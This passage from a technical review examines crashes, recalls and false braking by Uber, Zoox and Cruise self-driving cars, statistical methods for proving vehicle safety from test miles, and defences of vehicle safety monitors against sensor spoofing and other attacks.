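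The agency also cited research showing that people detect failures less reliably when an automated system seldom fails. A human monitor's coverage can therefore fall as the driving improves, as the lidar monitor's did in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation. The human faces a harder mix of hazards and also pays less attention.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with several changes. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while the ADS drove. The ADS no longer paused before emergency braking. It braked even when it could only reduce the impact, and it could increase its braking four times as fast as before. It also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Two employees rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

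Uber reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. With the braking figures used in earlier examples, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from that speed and 39 metres from 45 mph. A faster car has to react to objects much further away, where sensor data are less certain, so the result may not hold at the speed of the crash.

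Uber also replayed the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the errors behind this crash, but weak evidence about other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what the software had to recognise.

### Cars that braked for no good reason

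The opposite failure led to a recall by Zoox, which develops driverless taxis. Within four days in April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two of its test cars, both Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's ADS. According to NHTSA's *PE24015 Open Resume*, both crashes happened in daylight, within the system's operational design domain (ODD), and caused minor injuries.

Zoox described the crashes in a chronology for regulators. In Las Vegas, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed from the left to the right of the car's lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. NHTSA noted in its *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) to Zoox that in both cases the car had braked for a road user who was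 not ahead of it.

Braking is a poor response to danger from behind. Suppose a motorcyclist is 10 metres behind a car and closing at 5 metres per second. If neither changes speed or direction, the motorcycle hits the car after two seconds, with a speed difference of 18 km/h. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the motorcycle hits it after 1.1 seconds, with a speed difference of 46 km/h, and the rider has less time to swerve. A monitor that predicts collisions in every direction but can only brake needs a rule for cases where braking would make the collision worse.

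Zoox filed a recall of 258 vehicles in March 2025 because their software could brake too hard in two situations. In the first, a motorcyclist or cyclist was approaching rapidly, as in San Francisco. In the second, the traffic light had just turned green for the Zoox car and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk (Claims Journal, 2025).

Zoox's cars have a separate collision checker, which is part of the company's safety case, so either the checker or the main driving system could have braked. The public documents do not show which one did. Zoox attributed both errors to "the Zoox ADS software". NHTSA defined the system under investigation as all the hardware, software and data that contribute to the ADS, which would include any checker. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA's closing summary, refers to hard braking "commanded by the ADS" without naming a subsystem.

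The wording is only weak evidence, because software that "incorrectly anticipated a collision" could be a collision checker or the main driving system, which also predicts collisions when it plans a path. Zoox may have told NHTSA more in private. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep all of an additional submission confidential because it described the system's perception, prediction, planning and control.

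The San Francisco crash has different implications for monitors depending on whether the checker or the main system braked. If the checker braked, the crash resulted from a false intervention and belongs in the second term of the crash-rate equation. If the main system braked, the crash resulted from a fault in ordinary driving that a monitor failed to correct, or perhaps could not have corrected, since a monitor that can only add braking cannot cancel braking that the main system has ordered.

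NHTSA analyzed hard-braking events beyond the two original crashes and found that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Three of the collisions caused injuries. NHTSA had asked Zoox for monthly mileage and for the number of times the ADS had braked harder than 0.4 g. These figures would give a rate of hard braking, though engineers would still need to judge which events were unnecessary. The closing summary includes neither figure.

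Zoox argued that the situations were rare, that the resulting harm was slight and that neither issue was a safety defect. It reported no cases after 28 April 2024, and none in its driverless taxis. NHTSA accepted data showing that a software update had resolved the problem, and closed the investigation.

Uber's fleet may have had a similar problem, but its records are even harder to interpret. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

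### Injuries without a crash

Sudden braking can also injure people inside the car, even without a collision. In September 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported on injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the records showed that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025.

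BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* gives more detail from the same investigation. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, most of them from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days. In at least two other cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox's drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist.

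Some of the stops came from what drivers call a "nogo" event, in which an internal problem shuts down the autonomous systems. Similarly, the supervisor design by Törngren and colleagues includes internal conditions that trigger a takeover when the main system is unhealthy. Even if a computer fault is diagnosed correctly, an abrupt stop in response can injure someone. Which subsystem detected the problems or applied the brakes is unclear from the accounts.

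These injuries don't appear in crash statistics unless something hits the car. The basic equation from earlier sections also misses them, because it counts a false intervention as harmful only if it causes a crash. A measure of total harm needs another term:

injuries from braking alone = rate of hard braking × chance that one such event injures an occupant

The records don't provide either factor. They also don't separate false interventions from necessary stops, and a driver can get whiplash even when the safety system works correctly, such as when the car brakes for a real child. Zoox told TechCrunch that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with millions of test miles. Waymo pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. Those figures mean injuries were rare per mile, but they don't show how much of the braking was necessary.

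Zoox's drivers told TechCrunch that the Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. The company's report that its update had worked could still be true, because the recall covered two specific situations and the drivers described objects that the system had wrongly detected. Fixing the cases that led to a recall does not show that the overall rate of false interventions has fallen.

### Smoke

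On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox taxi drove into the scene of an active fire. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and firefighters had not put out traffic cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote employee guided the car as it reversed, and firefighters then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt.

On 8 July, Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles with the software. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, which could lead to a crash or obstruct emergency workers. Zoox left the cause field blank. The remedy is an update that improves the software's existing ability to detect smoke.

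Smoke can block cameras and lidar at once, so it could have impaired both Zoox's main driving system and its monitor if both relied on those sensors. The filing doesn't show that this happened, because it mentions neither the collision checker nor the state of any sensor.

The sequence of events fits several explanations. The checker might have missed the danger because of the smoke. It might have detected an obstacle late and applied the hard braking that stopped the car, in which case it worked. Or it might not have needed to intervene before then, because entering a fire scene isn't a collision. A monitor that checks only for objects in the car's path could work as designed and still let the car drive over a fire hose or block a fire engine.

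This last possibility is a gap in the monitor's task, and more sensors would not fix it. The vehicle would need a rule to slow down or turn back when it can't see far enough, such as the speed limit that Bansal and colleagues derived from their lidar program's detection distance. To apply such a rule in smoke, the monitor would have to measure how far it can see, which is harder than measuring the distance to a van.

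Zoox estimated that all 105 vehicles running the software had the defect, but it found only one case in its records of a vehicle driving into a fire scene in this way. Because cars running the same software share its weaknesses, a large fire could affect several of them at once.

One event also provides very little information about frequency. The filing gives no mileage, but even if it did, a single event would be consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 events over that distance, at 95% confidence.

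### A fallback that made a crash worse

A self-driving car may have to make further decisions after it stops. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

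Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. In its recall filing, the company attributed the second movement to its collision-detection software, which had registered an impact but classified it as a collision with the side of the car. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after such a collision. Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In an analysis that accompanied the review, the engineering firm Exponent found that one of the car's cameras had captured the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her.

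Pulling over after a minor side collision is a sensible fallback, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is dangerous if somebody is under the car. The fallback therefore depended on the software judging the collision correctly, when it had just lost track of the person involved. The recall update made the car stay where it was after similar crashes. The public accounts don't show whether the collision software ran independently of the main driving system, so the case provides evidence about the fallback but doesn't establish the value of a separate monitor.

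The Clausthal delivery vehicle needs a human operator's approval for any restart. This rule would help in a case like Cruise's if the operator could see the whole area around and beneath the car, but it would also leave the vehicle blocking the road for longer after every false alarm.

In May 2025, Zoox recalled software that posed a related danger, because it might let a stationary car start moving with a person close beside it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the company gave two reasons why the risk does not arise at higher speeds. A moving car is very unlikely to lose track of a person nearby, and if a collision put the person there, "a separate, parallel system" detects the impact and alerts remote staff. This is a conditional safety claim, and the Cruise crash shows why its second condition needs testing. Cruise's software also detected the impact but misjudged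 what kind it was. Zoox's argument also requires the car to stay still until the remote staff have understood what happened.

Investigators depend on companies for much of this evidence. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because officials believed the company had not told them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but that poor internet connections interfered and the employees did not describe the dragging aloud. An official account written after the first meeting could have recorded that the car braked, hit a pedestrian and stopped, with no mention of the dragging.

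In the recall filing, Cruise calculated that without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A rate in that range would produce between two and 17 such crashes over the 170.7 million driverless miles that Waymo had covered by the end of 2025.

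## Inferring safety from test miles while the software changes

A type of crash that happens once every 10 million to 100 million miles is so rare that even a large fleet needs years of driving to measure its rate. The developer will change the software many times over those years, so the miles will come from different versions of the system.

### The arithmetic of driving without a fatality

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a self-driving fleet must travel to show that it is as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A vehicle with this rate gets through any one mile without a fatality with probability R = 0.9999999891. If each mile is independent of the others, it gets through n miles with probability Rⁿ. Testers want a distance so long that a vehicle this dangerous would complete it without a fatality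 only 5% of the time:

Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, testers need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. As a rule of thumb, the number of event-free miles needed is three divided by the human rate per mile. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human one. If a fleet's fatality rate is really 20% below the human rate, testers need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is lower.

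The vehicle must drive the 275 million miles without a death. A test that allows one death needs about 435 million miles, and testers must choose between the two tests beforehand. Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending a test after a bad result gives an unsafe vehicle another chance to pass by luck. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass the shorter test 5% of the time, but 7.6% of the time if testers responded to one death by extending the test to 435 million miles. Sequential tests let testers check the result as the data arrive, but they rarely reduce the minimum distance. At 99% confidence, one standard version can reduce it only if testers accept a chance of about 92% or more of failing a vehicle that is safe enough.

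The 95% describes the test. It is not the probability that a vehicle that passes is as safe as a human driver, which also depends on how likely the vehicle was to be that safe before the test began.

### Miles from earlier versions

The formula assumes that the fatality rate never changes. If the fleet of 100 cars gets new software every six weeks, each version drives about 2.5 million miles. If only the current version's miles count, driving them without a fatality shows that the rate is below about 120 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 110 times the human rate.

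In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe an argument for counting all the miles. If a safety monitor without machine learning prevents nearly all crashes, the vehicle's overall crash rate might stay roughly constant while the main driving system changes. They accept this only as a first approximation, because each new version presents the monitor with a different set of failures. The falls in coverage that Terrosi and colleagues measured in simulation give reason to doubt even the approximation.

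Engineers can also replay recorded drives through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues report that this is common and that it can replace new test drives if the replay is accurate and only the software has changed. A new camera, or the same camera in a different position, produces different data. Replay also becomes unreliable once the new software steers or brakes differently from the old.

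Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the developer would probably redesign the vehicle after a fatality, which could make the fatality data obsolete.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible crash rate before any driving, and updates it with the test results. A few million uneventful miles provide little evidence about very low crash rates, so the answer depends heavily on the prior, and no one can justify a probability for every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which builds on *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), needs only a few beliefs from the assessor. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable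 answer among those consistent with these beliefs.

In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The claim to support is that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit p. After n miles without a fatality, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

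The formula comes from a prior with only two possible rates. The prior assigns probability θ, the assessor's confidence, to a vehicle that only just meets the goal. It assigns the remaining 1 − θ to a vehicle very slightly worse than p, which fails the claim but is the unsafe vehicle that test driving is least able to distinguish from a safe one.

In the worked example, p is the human rate and ε is a hundred times lower, or one death in about 9 billion miles. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle meets this goal wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Solving the formula for n gives:

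n ≈ ln(19 × 0.1 / 0.9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. If the assessor's prior confidence is 10%, the required distance rises to 476 million miles. The two methods give the same distance at a prior confidence of about 49%.

The reduction in test miles therefore depends on starting with 90% confidence that the system meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, verifiable safety monitor could justify this confidence, but a goal of one death in 9 billion miles is demanding. If the main driving system alone would cause a death every 10 million miles, the monitor would need to prevent 99.9% of them. A proof of the monitor's logic can't justify 90% confidence that it will do so, because some hazards lie outside the proof. The method correctly combines a strong prior belief with test miles, but it doesn't provide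 grounds for that belief. It also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however far the fleet drives.

In the same example, a single death raises the total from 69 million miles to about 1.55 billion. The most pessimistic prior now assumes that a safe vehicle is almost perfectly safe, so a death is strong evidence that the vehicle is unsafe. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Raising that floor to one in 10¹² would reduce the total to about 920 million miles. No one can measure either floor, so an assessor should report how much the result depends on the choice of floor.

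### When caution produces optimism

The most pessimistic prior differs from question to question. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the most pessimistic prior for one question to answer another gives overly optimistic results.

Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence has seen 10 million miles without a death. If the question is how likely the vehicle is to be as safe as human drivers, the worst prior puts the 10% doubt just above the human fatality rate, and the answer is 91%. If the question is the expected fatality rate, the worst prior puts the doubt at nearly ten times the human rate, because a vehicle that dangerous would kill more people. An assessor who uses this second prior for the first question gets 96%, and the claim passes after 10 million miles instead of 69 million. The second prior gives the higher answer even though it allows for a more dangerous vehicle, because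 the clean record rules out such a vehicle more easily. A vehicle ten times as dangerous as human drivers would probably have killed someone already.

Missing details in the data can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, but some logs record only that it failed. If there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference.

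After one failure, accounting for the type of error matters a great deal. Suppose the assessor knows that the failure was a false intervention but has assumed a minimum only for the monitor's total error rate. The worst prior can then give a good monitor zero probability of intervening falsely, so a single false intervention proves that this monitor is bad. Confidence drops to zero, and no amount of correct operation restores it. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error, confidence can recover, but in one case this took about a thousand times as many correct decisions as in an analysis that ignored the type.

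The drop to zero reflects a prior that few assessors would defend. In practice, though, an assessor who doesn't know the failure types may believe the calculation is conservative when it isn't. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result.

They also allowed for doubt about whether successive decisions are independent. With any such doubt, confidence rose at first with each correct decision but eventually fell towards zero. A very long clean record might mean only that the vehicle has stayed in easy conditions.

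### Claiming that a new version is no worse

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to an update. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version's fatality rate is no higher than the old version's. With φ at 99% and the other beliefs as before, the worst prior contains three possibilities:

- Both versions just meet the engineering goal (89%).
- Both versions are just worse than human drivers (10%).
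- The old version is almost perfect, and the new one is just worse than human drivers (1%).

The old version's 69 million miles without a death make the second possibility less likely. They don't count against the third, because an almost perfect vehicle would have had a clean record anyway. Only miles driven by the new version can do that. The assessor needs about 19 million of them, or about 170 million if φ is 80%. The old version needed only 69 million in total because the assessor had direct confidence that it met the goal, whereas for the new version the assessor has only a comparison with the old one.

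Past a certain point, driving more miles with the old version increases the number of test miles the new version needs. This is because a better old record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally good and that the update made it worse.

Doubts also add up over a series of updates. If a developer is 99% confident that each of 20 updates made the vehicle no worse, it is guaranteed only 80% confidence that the last version is no worse than the first. Unless the versions in between have substantial records of their own, the latest one would need about 170 million miles.

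The claim is useful only if "no worse" refers to the crash rate of the whole vehicle, including its monitor, on the roads where it will drive. A better score for the main driving system isn't enough, because a vehicle with an improved driving system and an unchanged monitor can crash more often than before. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and libraries of regression tests, which check that the new version still handles situations the old one handled. A company can require these tests before each release, but someone still has to judge whether passing them justifies 80% or 99% confidence in the claim.

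### Growing a fleet in steps

A developer can begin operating cars before proving a lifetime fatality rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, study a more modest claim, such as a 90% probability that a fleet will cause no accidents in the next year. Safe operation on a small scale justifies operation on a larger scale, which provides more evidence.

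One reason to expand deployment slowly is that the initial safety assessment may be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025) gives an illustration from aviation. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces an accident risk of about one in a thousand per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, a 2025 paper, repeats the argument that expanding in steps is therefore inevitable for self-driving vehicles.

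In a simplified example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car will never cause a serious crash and knows nothing about its crash rate if that belief is wrong. Before the car has driven, the assessor can guarantee only a 90% chance of no such crash in a future period. After n miles without one, even the most pessimistic prior gives a 97% chance of none in the next n miles and a 95% chance of none in the next 3n. One million miles without a serious crash therefore justify about three million more at a risk of 5%. If those also pass without one, the total of four million justifies another twelve million at the same risk. The total risk over all the steps is at most 10%, because the car can cause a serious crash only if the original belief was wrong.

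Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the distance or time over which the risk stays acceptable. A growing fleet reaches this horizon sooner. If a fleet drives one million miles in its first year and stays the same size, it takes three years to drive the next three million. If its mileage doubles every year, it takes 15 months. A company can therefore control its risk by limiting how fast the fleet grows.

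The calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change. Bishop and colleagues contrast private cars, which millions of people would drive almost anywhere, with machines such as a self-moving crane in a factory. The crane works in a simple environment and its makers are under less pressure to update it quickly, so its past record better predicts its future safety. If a car gets a major update every six weeks, each update also needs an argument that the new version is no less safe than the last.

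### Why fewer takeovers don't show that a car is safer

Developers often test with a human driver who takes over when something goes wrong. Takeovers are much more common than crashes, so their rate is easy to track. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's published takeover data and found that the models could forecast takeovers well enough to help plan tests. But they reject using those forecasts to decide whether a car is safe.

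Some takeovers are unnecessary, for example when the driver is nervous or the ride is uncomfortable. A dangerous situation can also pass without a takeover because neither the car nor the driver notices it, and luck prevents a crash. As the car improves, drivers also trust it more and pay less attention. All counts in the invented example below are per million miles.

| | Old version | New version |
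|---|---|---|
| Hazardous situations | 100 | 120 |
| Driver takes over in time | 90 | 90 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 910 | 110 |
| All takeovers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Crashes | 10 | 30 |

Takeovers have fallen by 80%, but the new version gets into 20% more hazardous situations and crashes three times as often. A company that rewards its engineers for reducing takeovers could produce this pattern unintentionally, for example by smoothing the ride or telling drivers to wait longer before taking over.

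Even with an accurate count of hazardous situations, testers could not be sure that the last update was an improvement. A falling trend over 20 versions doesn't mean every version was better than the one before. If the twenty-first is much worse, the forecast for it will still look good until its failures appear in the data.

Takeover logs could be more useful if engineers removed the unnecessary takeovers and added the dangers that drivers missed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's forecast from such data could serve as a prior for conservative Bayesian inference, if the model's very confident predictions had a record of being right. Few people have checked such models at the 99% confidence level.

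Another approach replaces the driver's judgement with a measured quantity, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles. Statisticians fit a curve to the most extreme values and extrapolate to a gap of zero, which is a collision. Betschinske and colleagues report that this method has produced collision rates consistent with traffic statistics while requiring much less driving than a standard test. However, the results depend strongly on which quantity the researchers choose, and a software update may change the relationship between near misses and crashes.

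### Measuring the hazard rate and coverage separately

The most tempting way to reduce test driving is to estimate the hazard rate and the share of hazards the monitor fails to resolve separately, then multiply them. Suppose a car encounters 30 hazards in 3 million miles, and its monitor fails in 10 of 1,000 simulated hazards. Multiplying the two rates gives a best estimate of one crash per 10 million miles. If the testers instead multiply the upper limits of the two rates, each at 97.5% confidence, they can claim with 95% confidence that the car crashes less than once per 3.8 million miles. Showing this from road driving alone would take 11.5 million miles without a crash, so the shortcut saves about three quarters of the driving.

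A sceptical reviewer might reject simulated hazards and count only those that the current version meets on the road. To show at least 99% coverage with 97.5% confidence, the monitor must prevent a crash in about 367 hazardous situations in a row. If one such situation occurs every 100,000 miles, collecting them takes 36.7 million miles. If the monitor prevents every crash, those miles are also crash-free, and the ordinary formula for crash-free miles supports a claim of less than one crash in 12 million miles. Multiplying the upper limits on the hazard rate and the monitor's failure rate supports a weaker claim of less than one in 9 million.

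Measuring the monitor's coverage separately in simulation reduces the test miles needed only under the assumption that the simulated hazards are as difficult, on average, as those the current version meets on the road. A software update can make that assumption false, and an old coverage figure is then unreliable.

Bishop and colleagues likewise conclude that a monitor doesn't reduce the testing needed to show statistically that a car sold to the public is safe. A verified monitor can still count in the prior as a good reason to expect a safe vehicle, but the test miles have to be driven with the main system and the monitor together.

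Betschinske and colleagues rate the method as promising because studying the events that lead to a failure also teaches engineers about the system. In their version for false interventions, engineers count how often an emergency-braking system wrongly predicts a collision, then estimate how often such a prediction leads to braking. Recordings from older cars can supply the second figure, but only if their wrong predictions resemble those in the new car. Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for adjusting a figure from an earlier system to fit a new one.

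### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

Scenario-based testing runs the vehicle through selected situations in simulation or on a test track. Turning the results into a crash rate requires the frequency of each scenario:

crash rate = sum over all scenarios of (how often the scenario occurs × chance of a crash in it)

Testers often choose difficult scenarios because easy ones produce few failures. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each test by its conditions' share of real driving divided by their share of the tests. Suppose 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, but testers run 500 encounters in fog and 500 in clear weather. The car fails in 40 of the foggy tests and one of the clear ones, a raw failure rate of 4.1%. Each foggy test has a weight of 0.02 and each clear test a weight of 1.98, so the corrected rate is 0.28%.

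About 70% of that corrected rate comes from the single failure in clear weather. Without that failure, the estimate would have been 0.08%, and with a second one it would have been 0.48%. Testing mostly in fog shows how the car behaves in fog, but the overall rate may still depend on rare failures in ordinary conditions.

The sum also leaves out scenarios that no one has thought of. Betschinske and colleagues found methods for estimating how much of real driving a set of scenarios covers, but no specific threshold for how much is enough. Testers also have to assume that a car passing at 40 and 50 km/h would pass at 45, which isn't always true. Salako and Muhammad cite Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, who call for a stronger statistical foundation, including rules for when to stop testing, estimates of the remaining risk, and evidence for claims about a simulator's accuracy. Betschinske and colleagues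 conclude that no existing alternative can fully replace road tests.

Developers can apply the same weighting to data from the road. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as rain at night, and estimates a component's performance in each one. It then combines the estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. If the car can't determine whether it is raining, a result can count partly towards each situation, for example 0.8 towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather.

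The method was tested on a neural network that detects objects in a public collection of driving images. The table shows how many of the people in the images the network found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

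The overall figure of 65% does not show the poor result in fog, which is based on only 22 people. With so few cases, the true share in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, all well below 65%. The weighted total is also 65%, but its measure of uncertainty is 21 times as large as that of the overall figure, because it includes the poorly tested situations and the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

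These figures describe detection in single images, not crashes, and a car gets many chances to detect the same person as it approaches. The estimates also depend on identifying the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog improved even though the network hadn't. Finer divisions would describe the conditions better but leave fewer cases in each. Only one truck appeared in fog at night, and the network missed it.

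Separate safety estimates for each driving situation are most useful when the roads change but the software doesn't. If a company expands to a foggier city, it can keep the estimates and change only how much weight each one gets, as long as fog there is similar to fog in the old city. Retraining the network puts every estimate in doubt, and the rarest situations take the longest to test again.

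## Security claims and attack tests

Weighting situations by how often they occur gives a realistic crash rate only if nobody arranges them to cause a crash. A security claim covers the case where an attacker does, and its condition describes that attacker. An example is "If an attacker deceives at most one type of sensor and the monitor's computer is intact, the vehicle still stops in time." The conditions of an ordinary safety claim, such as working brakes and enough grip, still apply.

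Developers can measure how often their cars drive in fog, but not how often someone will try to deceive two sensors at once. A fleet may drive for years without an attack until someone publishes a cheap method that may work on every car with the same software. The ISO 21448 formula is little use here because past driving gives no reliable estimate of how often the trigger will occur.

### Why average coverage doesn't carry over

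In ordinary traffic, a monitor's coverage is an average over the hazards that the car happens to meet. An attacker can pick the type that the monitor handles worst:

coverage in traffic = sum over hazard types of (share of hazards × coverage for that type)

coverage under attack = lowest coverage among the types an attacker can create

In the earlier invented example, the monitor prevented 95% of crashes from easy hazards and 20% from hard ones, or 80% overall. Against an attacker who can create hard hazards at will, it would prevent only 20% of crashes.

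*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports a similar spread in simulations of an emergency-braking monitor. The monitor ordered braking in 99.9% of avoidable collisions when the vehicle ahead braked (all but 75 of 140,292), and in 76% when something crossed the car's path (26,276 of 34,663). The combined figure is 95% because the first type made up four fifths of the cases. The lowest figure for any hazard type also depends on how finely engineers divide the hazards. All 75 misses in the first type were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, so coverage for that narrower type must be lower than 99.9%, though a crash at low speed does less harm.

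In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on OpenPilot, a camera-based driver-assistance system, by feeding it errors of the size that earlier attacks had produced. Without protection, the simulated vehicle crashed in every run. The table shows how many of those crashes emergency braking prevented, with 120 runs for each type of attack.

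| What the attack falsifies | Braking system has its own data | Braking system shares the false data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the vehicle ahead | 100% | 19% |
| Steering | 41% | 40% |
| Both | 42% | 26% |

Independent data made a very large difference when the attack falsified the distance, but almost none when it falsified the steering, because a system that can only brake can't keep a car in its lane. The independent system prevented 61% of crashes on average across the three types of attack, but it would prevent 41% if the attacker could choose the type.

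### Defences and the conditions they need

A separate monitor can resist an attack on the main driving system if the attacker has no route from one to the other. The International Transport Forum's *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018) recommends that safety-critical functions such as steering and braking have their own processors, memory and power supply, and that avoiding a crash should never depend on outside communication alone. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) gives a reason for the second recommendation. In its simulations, vehicles exchanged messages about their movements, and the software controlling their speed acted on false messages in every attack case. One stationary sender reported a speed of 46 metres per second (166 km/h).

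Developers can easily overlook software updates as a route for attack. If the main system and the monitor receive updates through the same service, an intruder in that service could alter both. The International Transport Forum wants updates to safety-critical functions to be rare, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that protections weaken over a vehicle's life as attackers' skills and tools improve. Developers need updates to fix a monitor's known flaws, but delivering them remotely gives attackers another way in. A small monitor reduces this problem because it probably needs fewer fixes.

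Additional sensors help against a targeted attack only if they differ. According to *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), redundancy protects against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows a particular sensor and targets it. A method that fools one lidar will probably fool a second one of the same model. If the sensors are of different types, the protection depends on the rule that combines their readings. The table assumes that every sensor the attacker leaves alone works correctly.

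| When the monitor brakes | Types an attacker must deceive to hide a real obstacle | Types an attacker must deceive to cause false braking |
|---|---|---|
| If either of two types detects an obstacle | 2 | 1 |
| Only if both of two types detect it | 1 | 2 |
| If at least two of three types detect it | 2 | 2 |

If an attacker can deceive one type of sensor, protecting against both attacks requires at least three types. Three are enough only in good conditions. If fog has already blinded the camera, the attacker can hide an obstacle by deceiving one more type.

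Attackers can also target the software that combines sensor data. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that only a few examined combined sensors. In their simulation, a coordinated attack on two types of sensor produced a false obstacle that checks on either sensor alone would not have exposed.

Certified control uses cryptographic signatures to protect sensor data on its way to the monitor. Jackson and colleagues argue that even malicious software in the main driving system therefore could not make a dangerous situation look safe. This requires the signing keys to stay secret. The International Transport Forum describes a German carmaker that used the same key for all its cars, which let researchers forge requests to unlock them within minutes. If a fleet's monitors shared a key, its theft could undermine all of them in the same way.

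A signature shows which sensor produced a reading, but not whether the reading represents the road correctly. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) studies reflections that make a lidar report an obstacle where there is none. These false readings would carry valid signatures because the lidar did measure its own laser pulses. Certified control should still work well against attacks that erase readings, because the missing points leave a gap in the certificate and the monitor stops the car. The attack then causes an unnecessary stop instead of a collision with a hidden obstacle.

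Stopping is also the usual response when two channels disagree and the monitor can't determine which one is wrong. Stopping is safe only where the car won't be hit, and an attacker may be able to choose where the car stops.

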